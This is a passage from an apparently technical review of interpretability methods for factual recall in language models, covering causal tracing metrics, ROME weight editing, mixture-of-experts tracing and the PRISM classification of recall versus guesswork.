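Here $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is what component $i$ would output given its present input, $h'_i$ is its output on the changed prompt, and $m_i$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $m_i = 0$ the component works as usual, and at $m_i = 1$ the changed prompt's activation replaces its output entirely. Gradient descent then adjusts all the $m_i$ at once to minimise

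$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the measured effect. The first term rewards a large joint effect, the second penalises large sets, and the third penalises values between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues increase the two penalties gradually and stop when few enough components have an $m_i$ above 0.5.

They compared this search with two simpler ones. The first ranks components by their individual effects and takes the highest. The second, a greedy search, repeatedly adds the component that most increases the joint effect. The table gives their scores for the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 medium on a test of gender bias, where a higher score means a larger joint effect.

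| Method | Best 10% of heads | Best 40% of heads | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Highest single effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| Gradient search of Yan and colleagues | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

Ranking heads by their single effects works fairly well for a small set, but it falls behind greedy selection as the set grows because it doesn't account for what each head adds to those already chosen. The best random set containing a tenth of the heads reaches about two thirds of the greedy score, so a strong joint effect from a large patch is weak evidence about the particular components in it.

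The gaps are far larger for MLP units, including on 200 factual prompts from CounterFact, but the factual results are hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues define their factual measure as a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, yet some of the scores they report are above 21,000, so they must have used some other measure or scale. The ranking of the methods may well be correct, but the size of the joint effects on factual recall remains unknown.

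For the memory-path hypothesis, a weak effect from restoring one layer is therefore poor evidence that the model did not recall the answer. A researcher can widen the patch, up to restoring a token's states at every layer at once, but this only partly solves the problem because restoring enough clean states brings back any answer. A sensible control is to restore a patch of the same size elsewhere, such as at a token outside the subject, and check that it has a smaller effect.

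The patch also has to be at the right token. In one of Meng and colleagues' traces, the decisive token of "Windows Media Player" is "Windows", and the last words of the name contribute little. A patch at the last subject token would miss most of the effect, however many layers it covered.

Restoring a state changes everything downstream of it, so an ordinary trace measures the combined effect of all routes from that state to the answer. Path patching measures a single route by sending the replaced activation to only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this can distinguish two cases that look identical in an ordinary trace: component A may act on the answer only through component B, or it may act directly while B merely amplifies or dampens the signal. A weak path-patching result applies only to the chosen connection, and the state may still affect the answer strongly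 by other routes.

### Scoring the result

Meng and colleagues measured changes in the probability of the right answer. A researcher can instead use its log-probability, which captures proportional changes, or the logit difference between the right answer $o$ and a chosen wrong answer $o'$:

$$\text{LD} = z_o - z_{o'} = \ln\frac{\mathbb{P}[o]}{\mathbb{P}[o']}$$

A researcher can also normalise any of these by the corresponding total effect. Two invented cases show how much this matters.

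| Invented case | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Total effect | Indirect effect | Normalised effect | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 80 points | 8 points | 10% | 0.59 |
| Hesitant answer | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 2 points | 1 point | 50% | 0.04 |

The restored state's indirect effect is eight times as large for the confident answer as for the hesitant one, but its normalised effect is five times as large for the hesitant answer. A detector that flags weak paths would therefore flag the hesitant answer if it used indirect effect and the confident answer if it used normalised effect.

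The total effect explains the disagreement, because corrupting the subject hardly changed the probability of the hesitant answer. Either the corruption was too mild, or the model wasn't relying much on the subject and may have guessed from the relation. In the second case, a normalised effect of 50% looks like a strong memory path when there is almost no path to measure. The normalised effect is also very sensitive to small changes in the corrupted probability. It would be zero if that probability were 0.29 instead of 0.28, and 67% if it were 0.27.

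Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem with a measure from earlier work on arithmetic, which divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. After a swap this probability is usually tiny, so the division exaggerated the differences between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak. When a researcher averages normalised effects over many facts, a few facts with tiny total effects can dominate the result. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect avoids this, but gives confident answers more weight. Setting a minimum total effect in advance also works, provided the researcher reports how many facts it excludes.

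Probability is also a flawed measure because the same change in logits can change it by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it starts. A state can therefore look unimportant just because the answer was far behind when the researcher restored that state. Log-probability reduces this problem when the probability is low, but it barely changes once the answer is already the model's top choice. Counting only whether the right answer comes first is even cruder, since it misses a state that closes most of the gap to the top answer.

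The choice of metric also affects where the fact seems to be. Zhang and Nanda calculated the ratio of the summed MLP effects at the last subject token to those at the middle subject tokens. After a swap, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability but 0.77 by logit difference, which means the middle tokens had the larger total effect in that last case. The early peak at the last subject token is therefore partly due to measuring probability. Someone who uses logit difference and looks only at that token may find a weak path because much of the effect is at other tokens in the subject.

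Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the John and Mary task, restoring one such head lowered the probability of the right name by 2.2 points in Zhang and Nanda's experiment. That name had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no head could have lowered it by more than 3 points, and the 2.2-point drop was within the usual variation among the other heads. Logit difference has no such lower limit and did reveal the head.

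Logit difference helps separate recall from guessing because it cancels whatever raises both answers equally. If a restored state gives later layers only the information that the answer is a city, "Paris" and "Kyoto" both gain, so the probability of "Paris" may rise while the logit difference stays the same. But the result depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and corrupting the prompt with noise does not supply one. (Zhang and Nanda used the paired prompt's answer in both conditions.) Logit difference can also increase when a patch merely disrupts the model, because the corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer, and pushing that answer down may look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately and computing several measures, which takes very little compute once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust logit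 difference most. That seems right for separating recall from guessing, as long as the total effect is reported too.

Practice has moved in this direction without settling on a standard. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers had largely stopped using Gaussian noise by 2024. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with two real prompts, about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes corrupting the input by altering it slightly and measuring the effect by logit difference. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) also uses paired inputs but scores them with summed probabilities. Yan and colleagues still use noise for factual prompts. Two papers that both report a "weak" effect may therefore have measured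 different things.

### Restoring a state or breaking it

Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run. A strong effect means the restored state was sufficient to bring the answer back, given everything else in that run. Researchers can also do the reverse and put a corrupted state into a clean run. If the answer then disappears, the clean state was necessary. Yan and colleagues use this reverse method. Geva and colleagues' attention knockout also tests necessity, but it blocks a connection instead of inserting a corrupted state.

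The two tests are not symmetric, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a network in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which produces the answer. Suppose A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. C needs both inputs if it is an AND gate, but only one if it is an OR gate.

| Intervention | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | No effect | Answer returns |
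| Restore A and B in the corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Break A in the clean run | Answer disappears | No effect |
| Break A and B in the clean run | Answer disappears | Answer disappears |

By symmetry, B gives the same results as A. In the AND network, the model cannot answer without A, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still off, as in Pearl's example of a drug that works only with aspirin. In the OR network, A can produce the answer alone, but breaking A does nothing because B can too. Each test therefore gives a zero for a component that matters in the network where the other test detects it. Restoring or breaking A and B together has a full effect in both networks, but then the researcher cannot tell which network it is.

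Factual recall plausibly contains both arrangements. If the model needs several MLP layers to assemble a fact, restoring only one will look useless, much as Meng and colleagues found. If the model has a spare route to the same answer, as researchers have found in real models, breaking one route will look harmless. In a real network, the effect will usually be reduced rather than exactly zero, because components rarely behave like perfect AND or OR gates.

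A strong restoration result also needs careful interpretation, because restoring one component can bring back an answer that depends on several. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" even though the head and the original word embeddings remain corrupted, because that output already combines the information they supply. Restoring the head alone fails because the "Peace" embedding is still wrong. Breaking any one of these parts in an otherwise clean run destroys the answer. Restoration therefore finds a point through which all the needed information passes, but it can miss other contributing parts that the breaking test would find.

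A weak effect from restoration is therefore weak evidence against recall. The evidence is stronger if breaking the same states also leaves the answer intact, and if both results hold when the researcher intervenes on neighbouring layers together.

### What to report with a trace

A reader can judge a weak effect only if the researcher states at least the following:

- the corruption method, with the size of any noise and the number of draws, or the replacement subject and its answer
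- which tokens the researcher corrupted
- the kind of state replaced, its token position and layers, and how many layers the researcher replaced at once
- whether clean states went into a corrupted run or corrupted states into a clean one
- the measure, including the wrong answer used for any logit difference
- the clean, corrupted and restored values, so that readers can compute both the total effect and the normalised effect
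- how the researcher averaged over facts, and which facts a minimum total effect excluded
- the effect of a patch of the same size at a position where none is expected

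## Whether the traced states are where the fact is stored

Every trace described so far intervenes on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes one prompt. Activations disappear when the run ends, but weights stay the same from run to run. If the model can still place the Space Needle in Seattle in a later run, the association must be in its weights. A strong indirect effect directly supports only the claim that a state carries the fact during one run, not the claim that particular weights store it.

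The severed traces showed that the run depends on the MLPs' computation. But it could depend on an MLP that doesn't contain the city, such as one that converts the name into a form later attention heads can use. Meng and colleagues made the stronger claim that middle-layer MLPs store the association, and tested it by changing weights.

### Writing a new fact into one MLP

Meng and colleagues call their method rank-one model editing (ROME). Each MLP in GPT-2 XL has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming state into 6,400 activations, and the second, $W$, turns those activations into the MLP's output. The method treats $W$ as an associative memory, where multiplying a certain pattern of activations (the key) by $W$ gives a certain output (the value). For the Space Needle, the key would represent the name and the value would contain properties such as its city.

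To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the key $k_*$. They put short random texts before the subject's name, record the activations at the last subject token in the chosen layer, and average them over 50 such texts.
2. Find the value $v_*$. They search for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" when they insert it at that token. A penalty discourages outputs that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else.
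3. Change $W$ so that it gives $v_*$ for $k_*$, while disturbing its output for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired output, $v_*$, and the output the old matrix gives for $k_*$. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, captures which activation patterns are common, and using it reduces the edit's effect on them. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of a single column and a single row.

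When ROME appeared in 2022, it edited facts unusually well. On 10,000 question-answering records, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer with 99.8% accuracy after editing, compared with 22.2% before. On the harder false statements in CounterFact, Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without changing answers about other subjects, while competing methods achieved only one of these. The researchers took these results as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

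A high success rate is not enough to support that conclusion. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the same 10,000 records, and nobody would take that as evidence of where the old answer was stored. ROME also chooses its value by searching for an MLP output that produces "Paris". A successful search shows that later layers respond to this MLP's output, but it doesn't show that the MLP stored "Seattle" before the edit.

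### Does a strong trace predict a successful edit?

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing measures a strong effect for that fact. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only on averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly.

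For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and calculated the normalised effect, taking the highest value at any token. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, at nine layers between the first and the last. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieves:

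$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{\text{edited}}[o_{\text{false}}] - \mathbb{P}_{\text{original}}[o_{\text{false}}]}{1 - \mathbb{P}_{\text{original}}[o_{\text{false}}]}$$

An edit that raises the false answer from 2% to 98% scores 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were very slightly harder to overwrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores could be explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. Layer alone explained 94.7% and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what layer alone explained.

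The first figure, 94.7%, is less impressive than it looks, because most of it probably reflects how badly editing the last layer works. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Where nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to explain. But these high scores can't account for the whole result, because Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, including whether the edit carries over to paraphrases and whether it leaves similar subjects alone. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other window sizes, and when they measured the trace only at the last subject token.

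They also considered that inserting a false answer might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with a trace, so they tried four variants, some closer to what a trace does. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Editing problem | Subject's name | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Intact | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely |
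| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" likely despite the noise |

They attempted each with four methods: ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance. Much of the variance was left to explain, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The link was clearest when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing has no practical use, and Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input it shares with tracing. Editing five layers to match the five restored ones made no difference, and neither did limiting the analysis to facts with a trace concentrated in a few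 layers.

Their explanation is that an edit can override information the model adds at other layers. Since each layer adds to a running total, a large enough change at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This is close to the original theory. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. If so, a fact's usual location would not limit where somebody could write a new one. But ROME also works well in GPT-J's first layer and in layer 25 of 28, which the conjecture doesn't cover. The two groups disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of layers barely affects a model, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage and admit that this makes their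 own hypothesis surprising. They could both be right if swapping neighbouring layers is harmless but moving a layer a long way is not.

t is possible that both are right, if exchanging neighbours is harmless and moving a layer a long way is not.

The null result could mean that the model stores facts where tracing points but edits elsewhere override them, or that tracing doesn't locate storage at all. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because even an edit that "erases" Spain can succeed by writing something stronger over it. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Researchers use tracing to find where the model carries information about a fact during a run, and editing to find where changing the weights best alters the answer. On this view, neither ROME's success nor the missing correlation shows whether the traces are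 correct. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with pointing to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

This is mostly favorable to the memory-path hypothesis, which requires only that certain states carry the fact when the model recalls it. The editing results don't contradict that. The finding that the decisive layer varied between facts, as it had in GPT-2 XL, is less favorable. GPT-J completed all 652 facts correctly, but many had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

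### The same search in other model families

Models don't all carry facts in the same place, which makes a trace less convenient as a test of recall. The early MLP peak does recur in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with more early attention than in GPT-2 XL. But across the 17 models that Choe and colleagues traced, the pattern depends largely on the model family.

| Family | Models | Strongest effects at the last subject token |
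|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL; GPT-J | Early MLPs; in GPT-2 Large, early attention as well |
| Llama | 3.2-1B, 3.2-3B, 3.1-8B | Early MLPs |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B | Early attention, with a contribution from early MLPs |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | Early attention, with a contribution from early MLPs |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama | 8B | Early MLPs |

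The DeepSeek models are existing Qwen and Llama models trained further on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model, and each one kept the pattern of the model it started from. Whatever produces the difference was evidently there before the extra training.

Choe and colleagues looked for the cause but did not find it. They considered MLP width, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and vocabulary size, and found a counterexample to each explanation. They also tested whether Qwen models need early attention to assemble multi-token names, but early attention remained prominent in the Qwen-based models with 100 single-token subjects. In all four models they tested this way, part of the effect moved to the token just after the subject, so a researcher who checks only the last subject token may underestimate the memory path for short names.

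The split between families that rely on MLPs and families that rely on attention is also imperfect. When Choe and colleagues severed the MLP layers with the most concentrated effects, the indirect effect fell by 84% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 89% in Llama-3.2-1B and 70% in GPT-2 XL. They attribute the much smaller drop for attention (8% in the Qwen model) to information bypassing a severed layer. That doesn't explain the large drop for MLPs, and the simplest reading is that Qwen models need their early MLPs too. When the researchers zeroed outputs instead, Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention, although its restoration results had pointed to MLPs, and the 7B DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

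Choe and colleagues recommend that people editing facts in Qwen models target attention more than MLPs. That may be good advice, but given Hase and colleagues' results, it doesn't follow from a trace, and someone would have to test it by trying the edits.

### One expert or the whole block

Many recent models make the search harder because each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP. In these mixture-of-experts models, a router picks a few experts for each token, so restoring the whole block's output restores the combined output of all the chosen experts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a strong effect from this kind of restoration comes from one expert. The study used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer, and Mixtral-8x7B,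 which picks 2 of 8.

They added noise to the subject as usual and measured the logit difference between the true answer and a false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". For each model they used 128 facts to find the layer where restoring the whole block helped most. They then isolated the contribution of each expert $e$ in that layer:

$$c_e(x) = \text{Block}(x) - \text{Block}_{\setminus e}(x), \qquad \delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noisy}})$$

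Here $\text{Block}_{\setminus e}$ is the block's output without that expert, with the router's other choices held fixed. Adding $\delta_e$ to the corrupted run restores that expert's clean contribution and leaves the rest corrupted. Lu and colleagues considered the experts that the router had picked for at least half the facts, selected the one with the largest average effect, and tested it on 128 new facts.

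| Result on the new facts, in logits | Qwen3, layer 44 | Mixtral, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of restoring the whole block | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Effect of restoring the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Selected expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounts for 51.4% of the block's average effect. Its contribution is specific to the fact, since inserting its contribution from a different fact had an effect of −0.032. But restoring the rest of the block helped about as much again, and the selected expert never brought the true answer back to first place. In Mixtral, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected did worse than the other active ones. The pair the router chose did beat random pairs from the same layer, though, by 0.303 on average, so the effect there comes from the pair rather than the selected expert.

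A researcher who traced that one Mixtral expert would find a weak path even though the block around it matters. The comparison can't show why the models differ, because they have different training data and tokenizers as well as different numbers of experts. Lu and colleagues also made all their replacements at the end of the prompt, not at the subject's name. They say that their results do not identify where either model stores knowledge.

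### One set of weights, two different traces

The difference between carrying a fact and storing it is clearest in Modica and colleagues' traces of SpiritLM. The traced effects were strong for written prompts and weak for spoken ones, even though the model used the same weights for both and so must have stored its facts in the same place.

Some of the weakness may come from the experiment. Modica and colleagues used synthesised speech, and an automatic transcriber got 19% of the words in the prompts wrong, partly because proper nouns are hard to transcribe. They also had to estimate which stretch of sound contained the subject in order to add noise to it. In addition, they suspect that the model's internal representations of speech and text point in similar directions but differ in size, so that a spoken name activates the stored association less effectively. If so, the model stores the fact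 but retrieves it poorly, and tracing alone can't show whether a fact is poorly retrieved or missing.

A site found in one model, or with one form of prompt, cannot serve as the place to look for weakness in another. Before calling a path weak, a researcher should trace facts that the same model reliably answers, in the same form of prompt, and cover attention as well as MLPs. Choosing the site on some of these facts and checking it on others, as Lu and colleagues did, guards against picking a layer that stood out by chance. Even then, the site may not be clearly limited to one layer. In Mixtral, they chose layer 19, but layer 21 did slightly better on the new facts.

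### What a general claim would need

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat such failures to generalise as a result of vague claims. They want interpretability researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that define it, and the rival explanations that would produce the same evidence. In their classification, causal tracing replaces activations and ROME replaces weights, so the two estimate different quantities. On this view, Hase and colleagues' result is much less surprising.

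Joshi and colleagues build their framework on Pearl's ladder of evidence. The lowest rung is observing that a state predicts an answer. The second is changing the state and measuring the average effect. The third concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. They place activation patching on the second rung and object when researchers describe its results as "the mechanism" for a behaviour. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, they point out that components can be sufficient to change the output without being necessary. They add that other components might perform the same function.

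A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The count depends on how strictly one reads ordinary words, and the study acknowledges that some of these verbs may just be convention. "Stores" is an obvious verb to check in the same way.

They are arguably too strict in holding that patching leaves third-rung claims, those about a single case, largely unverifiable. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one state changed and observe directly what that change would have done. But the rerun can't settle which change counts as "the model without this fact". Adding noise, swapping the name and zeroing an output are different ways to represent that model, and they can give different results.

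Whether a finding carries over to a new setting is a separate problem, which the causal literature calls transportability. A researcher must say how the new setting differs from the old one and why the difference doesn't matter to the effect. Nobody can currently do this for the early MLP peak, because Choe and colleagues could not identify which difference between Qwen and Llama matters. Joshi and colleagues suggest that transportability could explain why edits sometimes fail on paraphrases, but they have not yet shown that it can predict these failures.

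Under their requirements, a weak trace would show only that restoring these MLP outputs recovered little of the answer's probability in this model, with this form of prompt and this kind of noise. It would not show that the model failed to recall the fact. The model may have guessed, or it may have recalled the fact through early attention, at another token, in other layers, or by one of several equivalent routes.

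## Answering without a source text: telling recall from guessing

To test whether a weak path through the subject's MLPs separates guesses from recalled facts, a researcher needs answers whose origin is fairly clear before tracing. Correct answers alone aren't enough, because some may be lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues therefore developed PRISM, a method for sorting predictions by how the model probably reached them, and traced each kind separately.

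### Four kinds of prediction

PRISM applies three tests to a prompt and one of the model's top three predictions for it:

1. **Fact completion.** The prompt must state an incomplete fact, and the prediction must be of the right type, such as a place when the prompt concerns a birthplace. Predictions like "the" fail.
2. **Confidence.** The prediction must be among the top three for at least five different wordings of the prompt. If it appears for only one wording, it counts as unconfident.
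3. **No reliance on heuristics.** The prediction must depend on the whole fact in the prompt, and not only on a surface cue.

Saynova and colleagues use three filters to look for surface cues. The first checks whether the prediction repeats part of the subject, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The second prompts the model for the city or country where the subject's name is common, and flags the prediction if it is among the top ten replies. The third replaces the subject with a word like "He" or "It" and flags the prediction if it is still among the top ten predictions.

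These filters show only that a shortcut was available. A model may have memorised that a particular person with a Korean name is Korean, and the second filter would still flag the answer. The researchers therefore also use the subject's 2019 Wikipedia traffic to estimate whether the model could have memorised the fact. They treat a page-view score above 1,000 as a sign of likely memorisation.

The tests produce four groups. PRISM has to build these groups separately for each model because models differ in what they have memorised. The last three columns give the number of prompts with their predictions.

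| Scenario | How the researchers selected it | Example from GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Start of a Wikipedia sentence that does not continue with a name or number | "Benjamin later joined a number of": other | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subject, unconfident prediction | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
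| Heuristic recall | Invented subject, confident prediction, one type of surface cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
| Exact recall | Well-known subject, confident and correct prediction, no surface cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

Invented subjects are a good way to test heuristic recall, because a model can't have memorised the citizenship of someone who doesn't exist. But the exact-recall group contains only popular subjects and correct answers, while the heuristic group contains names the model has never seen, so a difference between their traces could partly reflect how familiar the name is. The groups also leave out false recall, such as Obama and Chicago. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL express only 191 different facts.

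### Correct answers that may not be recalled

Saynova and colleagues also applied their tests to 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which they regard as the basis of Meng and colleagues' conclusions. They found 510 predictions that may come from heuristics. The prompt filter flagged 335 of these, the name filter flagged 155, and both flagged the other 20. They also found 365 prompts whose subjects had popularity scores below 1,000, which makes memorisation unlikely. The two groups share 172 prompts. About 478 prompts, or 40%, passed both tests and are likely cases of exact recall.

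The 40% is a rough figure and could be too high or too low. CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the researchers could not test confidence, and some of the 478 may be lucky guesses. But the name filter flagged 175 of the 205 prompts where it applied (85%, though the paper gives 92.5%), and a filter that flags nearly every person's name will also flag many facts the model has memorised.

The total effect provided another check. Adding noise to the subject made the correct answer more probable on average for 22 of the prompts, and reduced its probability by less than 40% for another 37. Many of these prompts make the answer easy to guess without knowing the subject. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "professionally plays the sport of ice" with "hockey" with little help from the athlete's name. Across the dataset, answers flagged by the prompt filter tended to lose a smaller share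 of their probability under noise, with a rank correlation of −0.41. A researcher can therefore catch some cases of prompt bias by comparing the clean and corrupted runs, without restoring any states.

### Traces of the four groups

For each model, Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 predictions from each group, adding noise to the subject and normalising the effects. They also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout on GPT-2 XL, and the last two columns show how much the prediction's probability dropped.

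| Scenario | Effect of MLPs at the last subject token | Effect of late layers at the last prompt token | Drop from blocking the subject | Drop from blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Clear peak in the middle layers | Much smaller peak than for guesswork | 80% | 15% |
| Heuristic recall | No decisive peak | No decisive peak | Almost none | 20% |
| Guesswork | No clear middle-layer peak | Decisive | 40% | 50% |
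| Generic language modelling | No decisive role | Decisive | 7% | 50% |

Only the exact recall group has a clear middle-layer peak at the subject, and the Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence so far for the memory-path hypothesis. The paper's abstract cites both exact recall and generic language modelling as confirming the role of the middle MLPs. Generic language modelling does so by contrast, because the peak is missing when the model has no fact to retrieve.

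The evidence on heuristic recall is less clear. The researchers conclude that late MLPs at the last token produce these answers. Because the traces found no decisive site, they based this conclusion on decoding the MLPs' outputs into words, which shows that the answer is present at a certain point but not that the model needs it there. The knockout result is also odd. Answers like "Ukraine" presumably depend on how the name looks, yet blocking attention to the name reduced the probability of name-based answers only slightly, and it raised the probability of answers that the prompt's wording suggests. The knockout blocks only the direct connection from the name to the last position, so information about the name's nationality may have reached that position through the words in between.

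When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of fact completion in nearly equal numbers, the familiar peak reappeared, even though two thirds of the predictions came from groups that do not clearly show it on their own. An average with a strong peak can therefore hide many answers with weak paths. Using absolute effects makes this problem worse, and normalisation lowered the peak at the subject in their study.

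A trace may also look more like guesswork simply because the model gave its answer a low probability. The traces in the table come from the predictions with the highest probabilities in each group. When the researchers traced the predictions with the lowest probabilities, the last token had larger effects. They acknowledge that their confidence test may need improvement, or that models may work differently when their answers have low probabilities.

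Saynova and colleagues tested more directly whether the group can be identified from a single trace. They trained a small neural network on the effects at every layer for the first subject token, the last subject token and the last prompt token. On new examples, the network chose the right group out of four 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance.

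If a researcher used this classifier to flag every answer it does not label as exact recall, its results on fact completions suggest that it would wrongly flag 28% of recalled answers from GPT-2 XL and 13% from Llama 2 7B. It would miss 9% and 10% of the guesses and heuristic answers, respectively. These error rates are respectable, but the classifier uses the full pattern of effects, and a threshold on one middle-layer MLP effect would probably do worse. The true error rates for GPT-2 XL may also be higher. Its exact-recall prompts cover so few facts that different wordings of the same fact can easily end up in both the training and test data, unless the researchers split the data by fact.

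### Wrong answers with a strong subject path

Yu and colleagues studied cases that PRISM's exact-recall group excludes, where the model names the wrong object for a real subject. They drew about 80,000 prompts from ParaRel, which also supplied PRISM's wordings, and used only relations with a single right answer. They took the most probable capitalised token as the model's answer. The chat version of Llama-2 7B was right 49.7% of the time, Pythia 24.8% and GPT-J 26.6%, which left between 23,000 and 32,000 errors per model.

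The top-1% test divides these errors into enrichment failures, where the subject's MLPs did not retrieve the true answer, and extraction failures, where the MLPs retrieved it but later layers selected another object.

They then adapted causal tracing to wrong answers:

1. Run the intact prompt and record how strongly the model prefers its wrong answer $o'$ to the true answer $o$, using $y = \ln(\mathbb{P}[o']/\mathbb{P}[o])$.
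2. Add noise to the subject, and keep only those draws of noise that make the model prefer the true answer.
3. In the noisy run, replace one state with the state from the first run, and measure the preference again.

A large effect means that the state helps cause the error. The table combines these results with Yu and colleagues' other measurements, averaged over the three models.

| | Enrichment failure | Extraction failure |
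|---|---|---|
| Largest causal effects | Lower-layer MLPs at the subject | Upper-layer attention at the last prompt token |
| Association of the subject with the true answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of the subject with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Share of noise draws that leave the wrong answer preferred | 86% | 45% |
| Uncertainty of the prediction (entropy) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

In both kinds of failure, the subject has a stronger association with the wrong answer than with the true one, where association is the inner product of the two names' input embeddings. The noise results fit the explanation that extraction failures are near misses, in which the model has already retrieved the true answer and a small disturbance can be enough to change its choice. Uncertainty does not help distinguish the two kinds of failure. Yu and colleagues write that the model is less certain in enrichment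 failures, but their figures show a small difference in the opposite direction.

In enrichment failures, the clearest case of a model lacking the relevant fact, the largest causal effects on the wrong answer are in the MLPs at the subject. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the memory-path hypothesis, which would predict a weak path there. The MLPs still output something for an obscure name, and later layers use it. A strong path at the subject therefore shows that the MLPs contributed to the answer, but the contribution may be only a loose association.

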